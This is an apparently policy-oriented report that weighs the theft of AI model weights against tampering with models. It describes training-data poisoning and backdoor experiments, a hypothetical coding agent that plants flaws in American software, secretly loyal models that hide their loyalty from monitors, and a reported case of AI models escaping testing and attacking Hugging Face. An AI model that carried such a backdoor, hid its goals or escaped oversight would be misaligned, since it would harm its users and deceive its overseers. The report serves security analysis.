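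In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. They allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

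China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Jones (2026) wrote in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those American models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

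Distillation is also common outside China, and often legitimate. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that major developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. Just Security, an online journal, describes the disputed campaigns as adversarial because they relied on fraudulent accounts and evaded the developers' defences. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

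If even part of the accusation is true, a rival can learn much of what it wants through customer accounts and has less reason to attack a data centre. But distillation produces only an imitation of the model. The rival still needs its own base model and must pay for training, and it learns only from the answers it receives. The agencies advise companies to alter those answers subtly when they suspect a distillation campaign.

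Kimi K3's test results suggest how far an imitation can fall short of the original. CAISI and AISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

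### Abilities that developers hold back

Nobody can distil a model they cannot query, and American developers have begun to restrict the models that are best at hacking. Engadget reports that Anthropic offers Mythos only to participants in Project Glasswing, and created Fable to bring some of Mythos's abilities to the public. OpenAI requires organisations to register before they can use its models most capable of exploitation. The US government has also restricted access. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the government required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

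Theft could give someone excluded by these restrictions capabilities that no customer account or download provides. The difference can be large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview, the version from April 2026, around seven months ahead of the trend. AISI also considered it one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, but cautioned that the four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

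In early summer this was a convincing answer to the objection. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking at its release, was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Then in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on practice hacking tasks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It gave selected security partners two weeks to evaluate the model and then published the weights.

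eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the developer's own figures comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%, but well behind at exploiting them, with 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

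The House Homeland Security Committee makes the stronger claim that, in September, an American frontier developer found Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits without human help. This needs independent confirmation, because the developer competes with Zhipu and the report's two chairmen are campaigning against reliance on Chinese models. But it is no longer safe to say that open models lack the abilities that Anthropic withheld in April. The answer now holds only for newer restricted models such as Mythos 5, and only until open models catch up with them.

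### How many months a theft buys

The value of a stolen model depends on how long the thief has it before everyone else can download an equal. Count in months from the closed model's release. Let L be the lag before an open model matches it, t the time of the theft, and s the time the thief needs to get the copy running. Then:

advantage = L − t − s

Suppose Northmere, the invented company from earlier sections, releases a model on 1 January. A thief copies it on 1 February and has it running on 1 March, so t and s are both one month. With a four-month lag, an equally good open model appears on 1 May, giving the thief a two-month advantage. With a twelve-month lag, the open model appears the following January and the advantage is ten months, so tripling the lag makes the advantage five times as long.

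If the thief copies the weights on 1 November, two months before the model's release, t is minus two and the advantage grows to five months under the short lag and thirteen under the long one. The extra three months more than double the advantage in the first case and add less than a third in the second. As open models catch up, developers therefore have more reason to concentrate their protection on unreleased models.

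AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to repair their systems before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The February theft leaves them two months under either lag, because the thief is running an unrestricted copy by March. They lose two months of warning under the shorter lag and ten under the longer one.

Sudden jumps make L hard to predict. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of Epoch's trend line. If open models had stayed four months behind that line, they would have needed eleven months to match it. According to the House committee, an open model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in about five months. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on its first day and needed a month to set it up would have expected a ten-month advantage but had only about four.

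*AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The lags that testers measured in 2026 do not support a figure that high for one stolen model. To gain years, a thief would probably have to keep stealing new versions or also learn the developer's methods. But a criminal does not need a lead of years to misuse a stolen model. Although two months with Northmere's coding assistant might only save a criminal some subscription fees, the same time with an unrestricted model that excels at hacking could be enough to break into many systems before their owners have repaired them.

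## The case for giving tampering equal or higher priority

The case for ranking tampering at least as high as theft starts from the access that a deployed model already has. Banks and government departments let Northmere's assistant work on their code and trust what it writes, so an attacker who changes the model can reach them through it. A thief who copies the model must still find people to attack.

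Banerjee and Aarne make the fullest case in *AI Integrity*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They argue that integrity is neglected, which supports spending more on it. Concluding that tampering deserves equal or higher priority also requires believing that a successful attack would do harm comparable to that of theft.

Banerjee and Aarne give several examples of such harm. Intelligence analysts might rely on a model that consistently underestimates an adversary, officials might read briefings slanted towards a foreign government's interests, and a military drone might not fire when it detects a particular marking. They expect these failures to do more harm as agencies build AI into their daily work, because a model that many departments consult also shapes what those departments believe. Their most detailed example is a coding agent, an AI system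 that writes and changes software with little supervision.

### The coding-agent scenario

The scenario takes place in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent billions of dollars finding unknown flaws in software and planting backdoors in thousands of programs. This has worked well, but each target takes separate work, and defenders keep repairing the flaws. Now that a handful of coding agents write most American software, one corrupted model could replace thousands of separate operations.

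The intelligence officers send fraudulent messages to employees of a leading AI company and obtain the credentials of several pre-training engineers. Once inside, they study how the company filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with material that the filters will miss, and the company collects it to train its next model.

The new agent writes ordinary code for most users. When it detects signs that the software is American, it sometimes adds a subtle security flaw, but rarely enough to keep its error rate within the normal range for AI-written code. Within weeks of its release, millions of engineers use it. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the resulting software, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to take control of financial, military and industrial systems.

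Researchers at the AI company discover the tampering nine months later. Withdrawing the agent does not remove the flaws already in customers' software. Suppose Northmere's agent had written 1,000 programs for a bank in that time. An untouched agent might have left serious flaws in 190 of them, and the tampering raised the number to 200. The bank would have to examine all 1,000 programs, and it could not tell which flaws an attacker had caused. After a theft, by contrast, the bank would have nothing to repair unless someone used the stolen model against it.

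Banerjee and Aarne imagine that the government and companies would have to rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch, while Chinese software companies took customers from American ones. They may be too pessimistic about the rewriting. The bank does not need to know which flaws were deliberate if it can find and repair all the serious ones. AI models are now very good at finding flaws and could speed up the search, though the bank would want to use one from a different developer.

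Banerjee himself doubts an earlier step, since testers could plausibly have noticed a backdoor that responds to all American code. He worries more about a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase, but that would require a separate break-in for every target, which the officers wanted to avoid. Such a backdoor would still be useful to them, because the agent could keep adding new flaws as engineers repaired the old ones.

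Two other steps are uncertain. Banerjee acknowledges that the developer's later training may remove the effect of poisoned pre-training data. The scenario also does not explain how the officers would find the new flaws, many of which would be in private code they had never seen. It is therefore better evidence of how much damage a successful attack could do than of how likely an attack is to succeed.

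### How much depends on these models

The scenario requires a model that many people use for important work. The best-known figure for the number of users is ChatGPT's. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview for the newsletter Big Technology, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in autumn 2026, up from 1 billion two months earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the figure counts people and comes from OpenAI itself.

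The number of ChatGPT users gives an idea of how many people a change to ChatGPT could reach, but not how many it would harm. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as an official who drafts policy with ChatGPT every day. Users also may not all get answers from the same model.

Figures for AI-written code are closer to the scenario. When Banerjee and Aarne were writing, major technology companies reported that AI generated 25% to 30% of their new code. Banerjee and Aarne's guess of 95% for 2028 drew on a statement by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that AI had written all his contributions in December 2025. One enthusiast's experience is weak evidence for a forecast about a whole industry, but some companies have since moved much closer to 95%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's share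 reached 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Claude writes more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The 90% figure is the leadership's estimate and includes scripts and experiments.

Both companies sell coding models, so they are poor guides to what a bank or hospital does. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes notes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai has since said such percentages are no longer a meaningful measure, because AI now influences nearly every line Google ships.

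These percentages also don't measure how carefully people check the code. Google's engineers have to approve all the code in its 75%, which gives them a chance to catch a planted flaw. But the flaws in this scenario look like ordinary mistakes, and reviewers already miss many of those.

Public records of software projects are a more independent source. Developers usually propose a change to a shared project through a pull request, which others can accept or reject. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an online tracker that samples public projects, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of pull requests up to late September. Across a million repositories of critical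 open-source software, agents co-authored only 10% in May, up from 2% the previous October, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026).

The lowest of these figures probably matters most, because much other software is built on those critical projects. The figures cover different months, so timing may explain part of the gap between 10% and 40%. All three counts miss code that a programmer copied from a chatbot and include trivial changes.

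Amplifying's data also support the premise that a few agents do most of the work. Its table for late October attributes about 1.6 million pull requests in a week to Claude Code, 334,000 to OpenAI's Codex and 128,000 to Cursor. Claude Code accounts for roughly three-quarters of the pull requests from the six agents listed, though the Codex figure is an estimate and the data omit agents that leave no mark on their work. Claude Code can run more than one model, so corrupting a single model would not necessarily affect everything the agent writes.

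Evidence on government use is older and vaguer. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Their summary overstates this as "over 60%" using it daily. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, while the number of contracts grew from 254 to 657. The department may spend far less than the potential value. Neither the survey nor the contract data measures how often officials use a frontier model for decisions that would be dangerous to corrupt.

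### What hidden leanings have done to users

No large harm from tampering with a frontier model is publicly known. Banerjee notes that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it, so the most successful operations may never become public. The lack of known cases is therefore not proof of safety, though Banerjee's point is not evidence that attacks have occurred. Researchers can, however, measure the behaviour of models with undisclosed leanings, whatever the cause of those leanings.

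CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the result closest to the coding-agent scenario. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied a line in the model's instructions about whom the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of that line, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code's security from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

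DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the instructions included no added description. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, an increase of about 43% that CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". The company also reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left its administration page, with sensitive user data, open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time, but found much less serious flaws in a website for a football fan club.

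A buyer could easily miss this. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, compares DeepSeek-R1's baseline of 19% with 16% for a Western open model. An ordinary security test would have shown only that difference of three percentage points, not the larger one that appeared with the word Tibet.

The size of the effect is less certain than one might expect from the total number of requests, because each version of the instructions received only 250 answers. A rate of 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on only 250 answers, chance could produce a gap that wide for a few of the 121 versions. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, because several related topics had similar effects.

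One attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce the result. *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of two of CrowdStrike's political descriptions and a neutral one. The team used 20 tasks with five answers to each and saw no noticeable difference. With 100 answers for each description, though, it would usually have missed a real rise from 19% to 27%. In one version, its grader also rated 85% of the code vulnerable without any political description, which left little room for an increase. The team had no security background, and CrowdStrike had not published many details of its method. The failed replication is a reason to want a larger independent test, but it does not refute the original finding.

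CrowdStrike did not show tampering, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to respect the Chinese Communist Party's values, as Chinese law requires, and that the model came to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this kind of side effect, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. If CrowdStrike is right, the developer caused the flaws by accident. The experiment is still relevant to tampering because it suggests that a model's code can become less secure for particular groups while its overall performance looks normal.

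xAI's Grok 4 provides a case that involves one person. Edwards (2025), in *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*, reports that the AI researcher Simon Willison documented the model searching for its owner's opinions when asked about controversial topics. In an answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to a second-hand account, iphonewalle's *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

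*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes Grok 4's behaviour as systematic, while Edwards calls it occasional. Nobody showed that it was deliberate. Forethought notes that xAI called it an unintended result of the model's knowledge of where it came from. Forethought's definition of a secret loyalty requires someone to have caused it on purpose, so Grok 4 does not qualify. The behaviour was also not well hidden, because the model's written reasoning mentioned looking for Musk's views. No one measured whether these answers changed what users believed.

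Western models have political leanings too. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies and randomly varied which power supported each one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policies substantially lower when China or Russia supported them than when the United States or the European Union did. DeepSeek was the main exception. When asked to justify their scores, the models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of surveillance or geopolitical risk. An official who asked for a neutral assessment might therefore get one that depended partly on who supported the policy. The experiment gives no sign of tampering, and a model could have learned these associations from ordinary text.

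*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that refusals by Chinese-developed models vary with China's domestic politics. The evidence that these models single out political requests more than American models do was weak and depended on which models were compared. The study could not determine whether national regulation or something else caused the pattern, so it does not show tampering.

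Experiments with human participants come closer to measuring harm. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Jillian Fisher and colleagues later found that people who discussed political decisions with a biased model moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. The researchers created the bias themselves in both experiments, but the results suggest that an attacker who slanted a widely used assistant could influence its users. However, Banerjee has found no successful attack on pre-training data that gave a model a meaningful political bias, and he considers such a slant relatively easy to detect.

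### Present models and future ones

The case based on present models is fairly modest. Attackers can already create simple backdoors, hundreds of millions of people use a few companies' models, and agents write a growing share of important software. Together with the neglect of integrity, these facts justify moving some security effort from preventing theft to preventing tampering. They do not show that tampering is the greater danger today, because nobody has documented a serious attack on a frontier model.

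Banerjee's case for ranking tampering higher depends mostly on models becoming more capable. He expects even simple backdoors to become much more dangerous if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) arrives soon. One kind of backdoor would let an attacker remove the model's safeguards with a password and misuse a powerful model without stealing it. Tampering would then carry some of the dangers that make theft worrying. Unlike a thief, however, this attacker would still be using the developer's service, where the developer might notice and close the account.

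Banerjee also imagines an economy in which millions of AI agents, mostly built on the same model, communicate with one another. An agent that had encountered a backdoor's trigger could pass it to others, so even a backdoor with an obscure trigger might affect more than a few users. He says he has not fully tested either idea.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee sets out three conditions under which a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty, his greatest concern, could cause a catastrophe. First, the attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty, which he thinks is already possible or nearly so. Second, the model must be able to hide that loyalty. He considers this the least certain condition, because developers can monitor a model's reasoning and deny it private ways to communicate. Third, the model must be capable enough, and have enough access, to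 advance its principal's goals. He expects this once AI can carry out AI research by itself, since a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

Claude's share of Anthropic's code is a step towards automated research, but a model can write code on request without being able to run a research programme. Banerjee expects the risk to become serious within a few years, and thinks attackers will probably wait until AI can automate research. If he is right, the lack of known attacks today is weak evidence about what will happen then.

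A developer still has a reason to prepare for tampering early. Provenance records have to be kept while a model is being made, so a company that starts in 2028 will have none for the models it trained in 2026. Current models can already be stolen, though, so an engineer may prevent more harm this year by protecting their weights than by keeping these records.

Customers may also have a defence against tampering that does not help with theft. Banerjee argues that a single attacker is unlikely to penetrate every leading AI company, so a government that suspected one model could check its work with models from other companies. A theft from one company is dangerous no matter how secure the others are. But Banerjee thinks rapid progress will more likely than not put one company far ahead, and a government that depended on that company's model would have no equally capable model to check it.

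## Which attackers want a copy and which want a changed model

How likely each attack is depends on who would attempt it. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a model. They rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, though they expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. They also list AI systems with their own goals as a near-future danger, and leave criminals out of the main candidates. They give reasons for each rating but no incident counts or expert survey, so the ranking is informed opinion. RAND's expert ratings do not help here, because RAND left poisoned training data off its list, judging it less likely to be a step in stealing weights.

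| Attacker | Gain from a copy | Gain from a changed model | Access | Penalty if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Leading abilities for its own agencies and laboratories | Spying, sabotage and influence through software the victim trusts | Hacking, recruited insiders, suppliers, public data | Diplomatic costs, sanctions |
| Criminal group | An unsupervised tool, or something to sell | A way into customers' machines | Hacking, bribery, public data | Prosecution |
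| Rival company | A product without the cost of training it | A weaker competitor | Hacking, recruited staff | Prosecution, lawsuits, lost customers |
| Ordinary insider | Money, a new job, service to a foreign state | Revenge, ideology, service to a foreign state | Already inside | Prosecution, under less tested law for tampering |
| Executive | Very little | A model that privately serves the executive | Can often override controls | Prosecution, dismissal |
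| Terrorist group | Help with weapons | Propaganda, failures in military systems | Mostly public data | Prosecution, military retaliation |
| Misaligned AI system | A version beyond the developer's control | Successors that share its goals | Whatever its work requires | Retraining or withdrawal |

Banerjee and Aarne do not discuss rival companies separately, and their table of penalties covers only states, insiders, terrorists and AI systems.

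### Motives

A state's choice depends partly on how good its own models are. North Korea has no frontier developer, so a copy would give it something it could not build. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which would pay for a serious attempt. China gains less from a copy because its open models trail America's by only months. The benefit to China of a changed model grows as American companies and agencies hand more work to AI.

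Tampering also carries a greater diplomatic risk than theft. Governments spy on one another constantly, and the usual response is an indictment or sanctions. If a hidden change to a model disabled weapons or power stations, the victim might treat it as an attack.

Banerjee and Aarne discount criminals because tampering takes skill and pays badly compared with ransomware or stealing the weights. They doubt that an attacker would profit from buying certain shares and then making a model too optimistic about them, because traders may not follow the model and regulators watch for unusual trades. But criminals have other ways to make money from a changed model. In an experiment published in October 2026, poisoned training data led a small AI agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. Ransomware gangs already buy that kind of access to company machines.

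A better reason to expect criminals to prefer theft is that tampering takes longer to pay off. A criminal who poisons training data earns nothing until a developer has collected the data, trained a model on it and released the model, and may never learn whether the poison worked. A criminal who steals a model's weights could put them on sale within days.

Rival companies want a model's abilities, and they can get many of them more cheaply through distillation than through a break-in. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, which is hard for the American companies to stop. Sabotage makes less commercial sense because a company that damaged a competitor's model would bear all the legal risk but share the benefit with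 every other company in the market.

Ordinary employees are already inside the company, and RAND's experts, who disagreed about many threats, generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. An employee who wants money or a better job has more use for a copy, while one with a grievance might prefer to damage the model. American law against stealing trade secrets is well established. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, when no foreign government is behind the tampering. They know of no case that tests whether the act covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company granted.

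Executives have little reason to steal a model they already control, but some might want one that is secretly loyal to them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Most would still need help from the engineers who run the training, and anyone who helped could later reveal what they did.

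Terrorist groups have the weakest means. RAND puts them in the third of its five grades of attacker, with hackers and disgruntled employees, and scores the grade on each method by its most capable member. A typical terrorist group is therefore probably less capable than its grade implies. Banerjee and Aarne expect such groups to attempt only crude poisoning of public data, though AI hacking tools could make them more capable. Banerjee and Aarne cite no attempt so far, so their rating of "moderately likely" is based on motive.

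A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could benefit from either attack. A copy of its weights on outside machines would survive a shutdown, and a change to its successor's training could pass on its goals. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the intelligence and independence for such tampering. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models have since escaped internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research group that investigated the July 2026 attack, concluded that the models seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's scoring worked. The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can break into a company without human direction, but it provides no evidence that these systems wanted to copy their weights or alter a successor.

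### The cost of getting in and out

RAND's grades roughly indicate the cost of breaking in and stealing the weights. Stealing from a developer at SL3 would take something closer to the next grade of attacker, with a budget of $10 million rather than $1 million. One more theft may cost a state much less, because state agencies, as RAND notes, reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for. But these agencies also have a limited supply of unknown software flaws, and may not want to use one on a less important target.

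An outsider who poisons public data doesn't need to break into the developer's systems or get anything out of them. The best-known evidence on how much poisoned data this takes comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

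The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

Larger models normally train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens, nearly 50% more than Banerjee and Aarne estimated.

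In two other settings, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In one, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on poisoned fine-tuning, observes that earlier studies also often succeeded with small numbers of poisoned examples.

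The figure of 250 documents is nevertheless a poor guide to what a spy would need. Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an intelligence service. The researchers used small models and tested the gibberish backdoor before any post-training. They also put the documents directly into the training data, so no filter could remove them. In the language experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

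Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more realistic attack. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to post-train them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server.

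The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. This way of counting favors the attacker, because a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7% if the attempts were independent. But an agent at a real company would receive far more than 32 requests. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

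A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, succeeding on only 10.5% of requests for the largest model. The difference matters because of the trade-off Banerjee described between a trigger's secrecy and its reach. A company's name already appears on its own machines and is uncommon elsewhere, so an attacker could target one company without breaking into it first.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measured how well later training removes a backdoor from small coding agents. Ordinary fine-tuning cut a standard backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, the rates were 44% and 55%. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 81% and 74% of the time. The attacker trained the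 backdoor into the model directly, so the results are more relevant to insiders and suppliers than to someone posting text online.

Poisoned text is cheap to generate. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens from a commercial model, the 250 documents would cost about $6, and the 100 million poisoned tokens in the agent experiment about $1,500. The cost of poisoning a frontier model depends on whether the attack requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a fixed number is enough, $1,500 might still cover it. If the attacker needs 0.1% of the data, the text would cost $1.5 million, and the attacker would have to place 100 billion tokens where the developer will collect them.

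Hu and colleagues do not settle whether the success of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned tokens or their number, because all their models trained on the same amount of text. They had some success with as little as one poisoned token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, but they ran each of those tests only once.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents would force the attacker to plant a thousand times as many, which would still be a tiny part of the training data. This assumes that the filter misses documents at random. A real filter might catch nearly every document of one kind and miss nearly every document of another, so an outsider who cannot test against it cannot reliably predict how many will get through.

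### The public record of theft

The two leaks that RAND counts involved people trusted with the weights. Neither required a break-in, and both made the weights available to anyone. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a version of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

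In the best-known criminal case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with technology companies in China. He did not take model weights, but the case shows that an employee can remove valuable material over many months and that prosecutors can charge such theft under existing laws.

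Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, apparently not counting leaks like those at Meta and Mistral. They do report other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed theft of weights seems to have become public between December 2025 and early October 2026.

### The public record of tampering

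The clearest case of deliberate tampering involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The intern had legitimate access, and there is no public evidence that a foreign state was involved.

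Russia's Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to poison models from outside. Banerjee describes about 150 websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to AI companies' web crawlers. He found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites after searching the web, but this doesn't change their weights. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation, mostly on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. NewsGuard, which raised the alarm, did not publish its prompts, so nobody can repeat its test exactly.

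The 250 documents worked every time in the laboratory, while the millions of articles had no proven effect. A likely explanation is that nothing else in the training data affected what the model learned to do after the trigger, whereas a great deal of accurate reporting contradicts a false claim about Ukraine. If so, planting a backdoor is much easier than changing what a model says about a well-covered subject.

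The incidents involving the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator are the closest thing to a public backdoor in a leading model. The two accounts, of an accident with Grok 4 and a deliberate attack on DeepSeek R1, probably describe separate events. Banerjee wrote about Grok 4 while still working on the longer report. That report's source for the DeepSeek attack is *Poison in the Pipeline*, an article Pliny co-wrote, so a main witness to the attack is the person who claims it succeeded. Outsiders cannot search R1's training data because DeepSeek has not published it. The Grok case is better evidence that public text can create a backdoor by accident than that someone can create one at will.

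### What an empty record proves

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights or secretly changed such a model. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a successful attack is to become public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful theft has a 30% chance of becoming public and successful tampering has a 5% chance. The chance that ten successful thefts would all stay secret is then about 3%, compared with about 60% for ten successful cases of tampering. On these figures, the lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence against frequent theft but very weak evidence against frequent tampering.

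The contrast disappears if theft is as easy to hide as tampering. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also says that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A state that used stolen weights only inside its own agencies might leave no more public evidence than one that had poisoned a model.

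Failed attempts may be better evidence than successes of how many groups are trying to poison frontier models. If many were trying, some would be clumsy, and developers or outside researchers would probably have caught a few of them. The known cases are an intern, a propaganda network with no proven effect on training, and a jailbreaker who publicises his work. This record suggests that few amateurs and criminals have made serious attempts. The record is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, which are better at hiding their failures and whose victims may have reasons to keep quiet.

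### Stuxnet and Operation Merlin

Because few cases involving AI are on record, Banerjee looks to the sabotage of nuclear programmes. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while showing their operators normal readings. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon.

Stuxnet resembles tampering with a model already in service, because it altered equipment that Iran relied on and hid the effects. But its makers knew which machines they were attacking and what counted as damage. Someone who poisons training data is targeting a model that does not exist yet, and the attacker may be unable to test the result.

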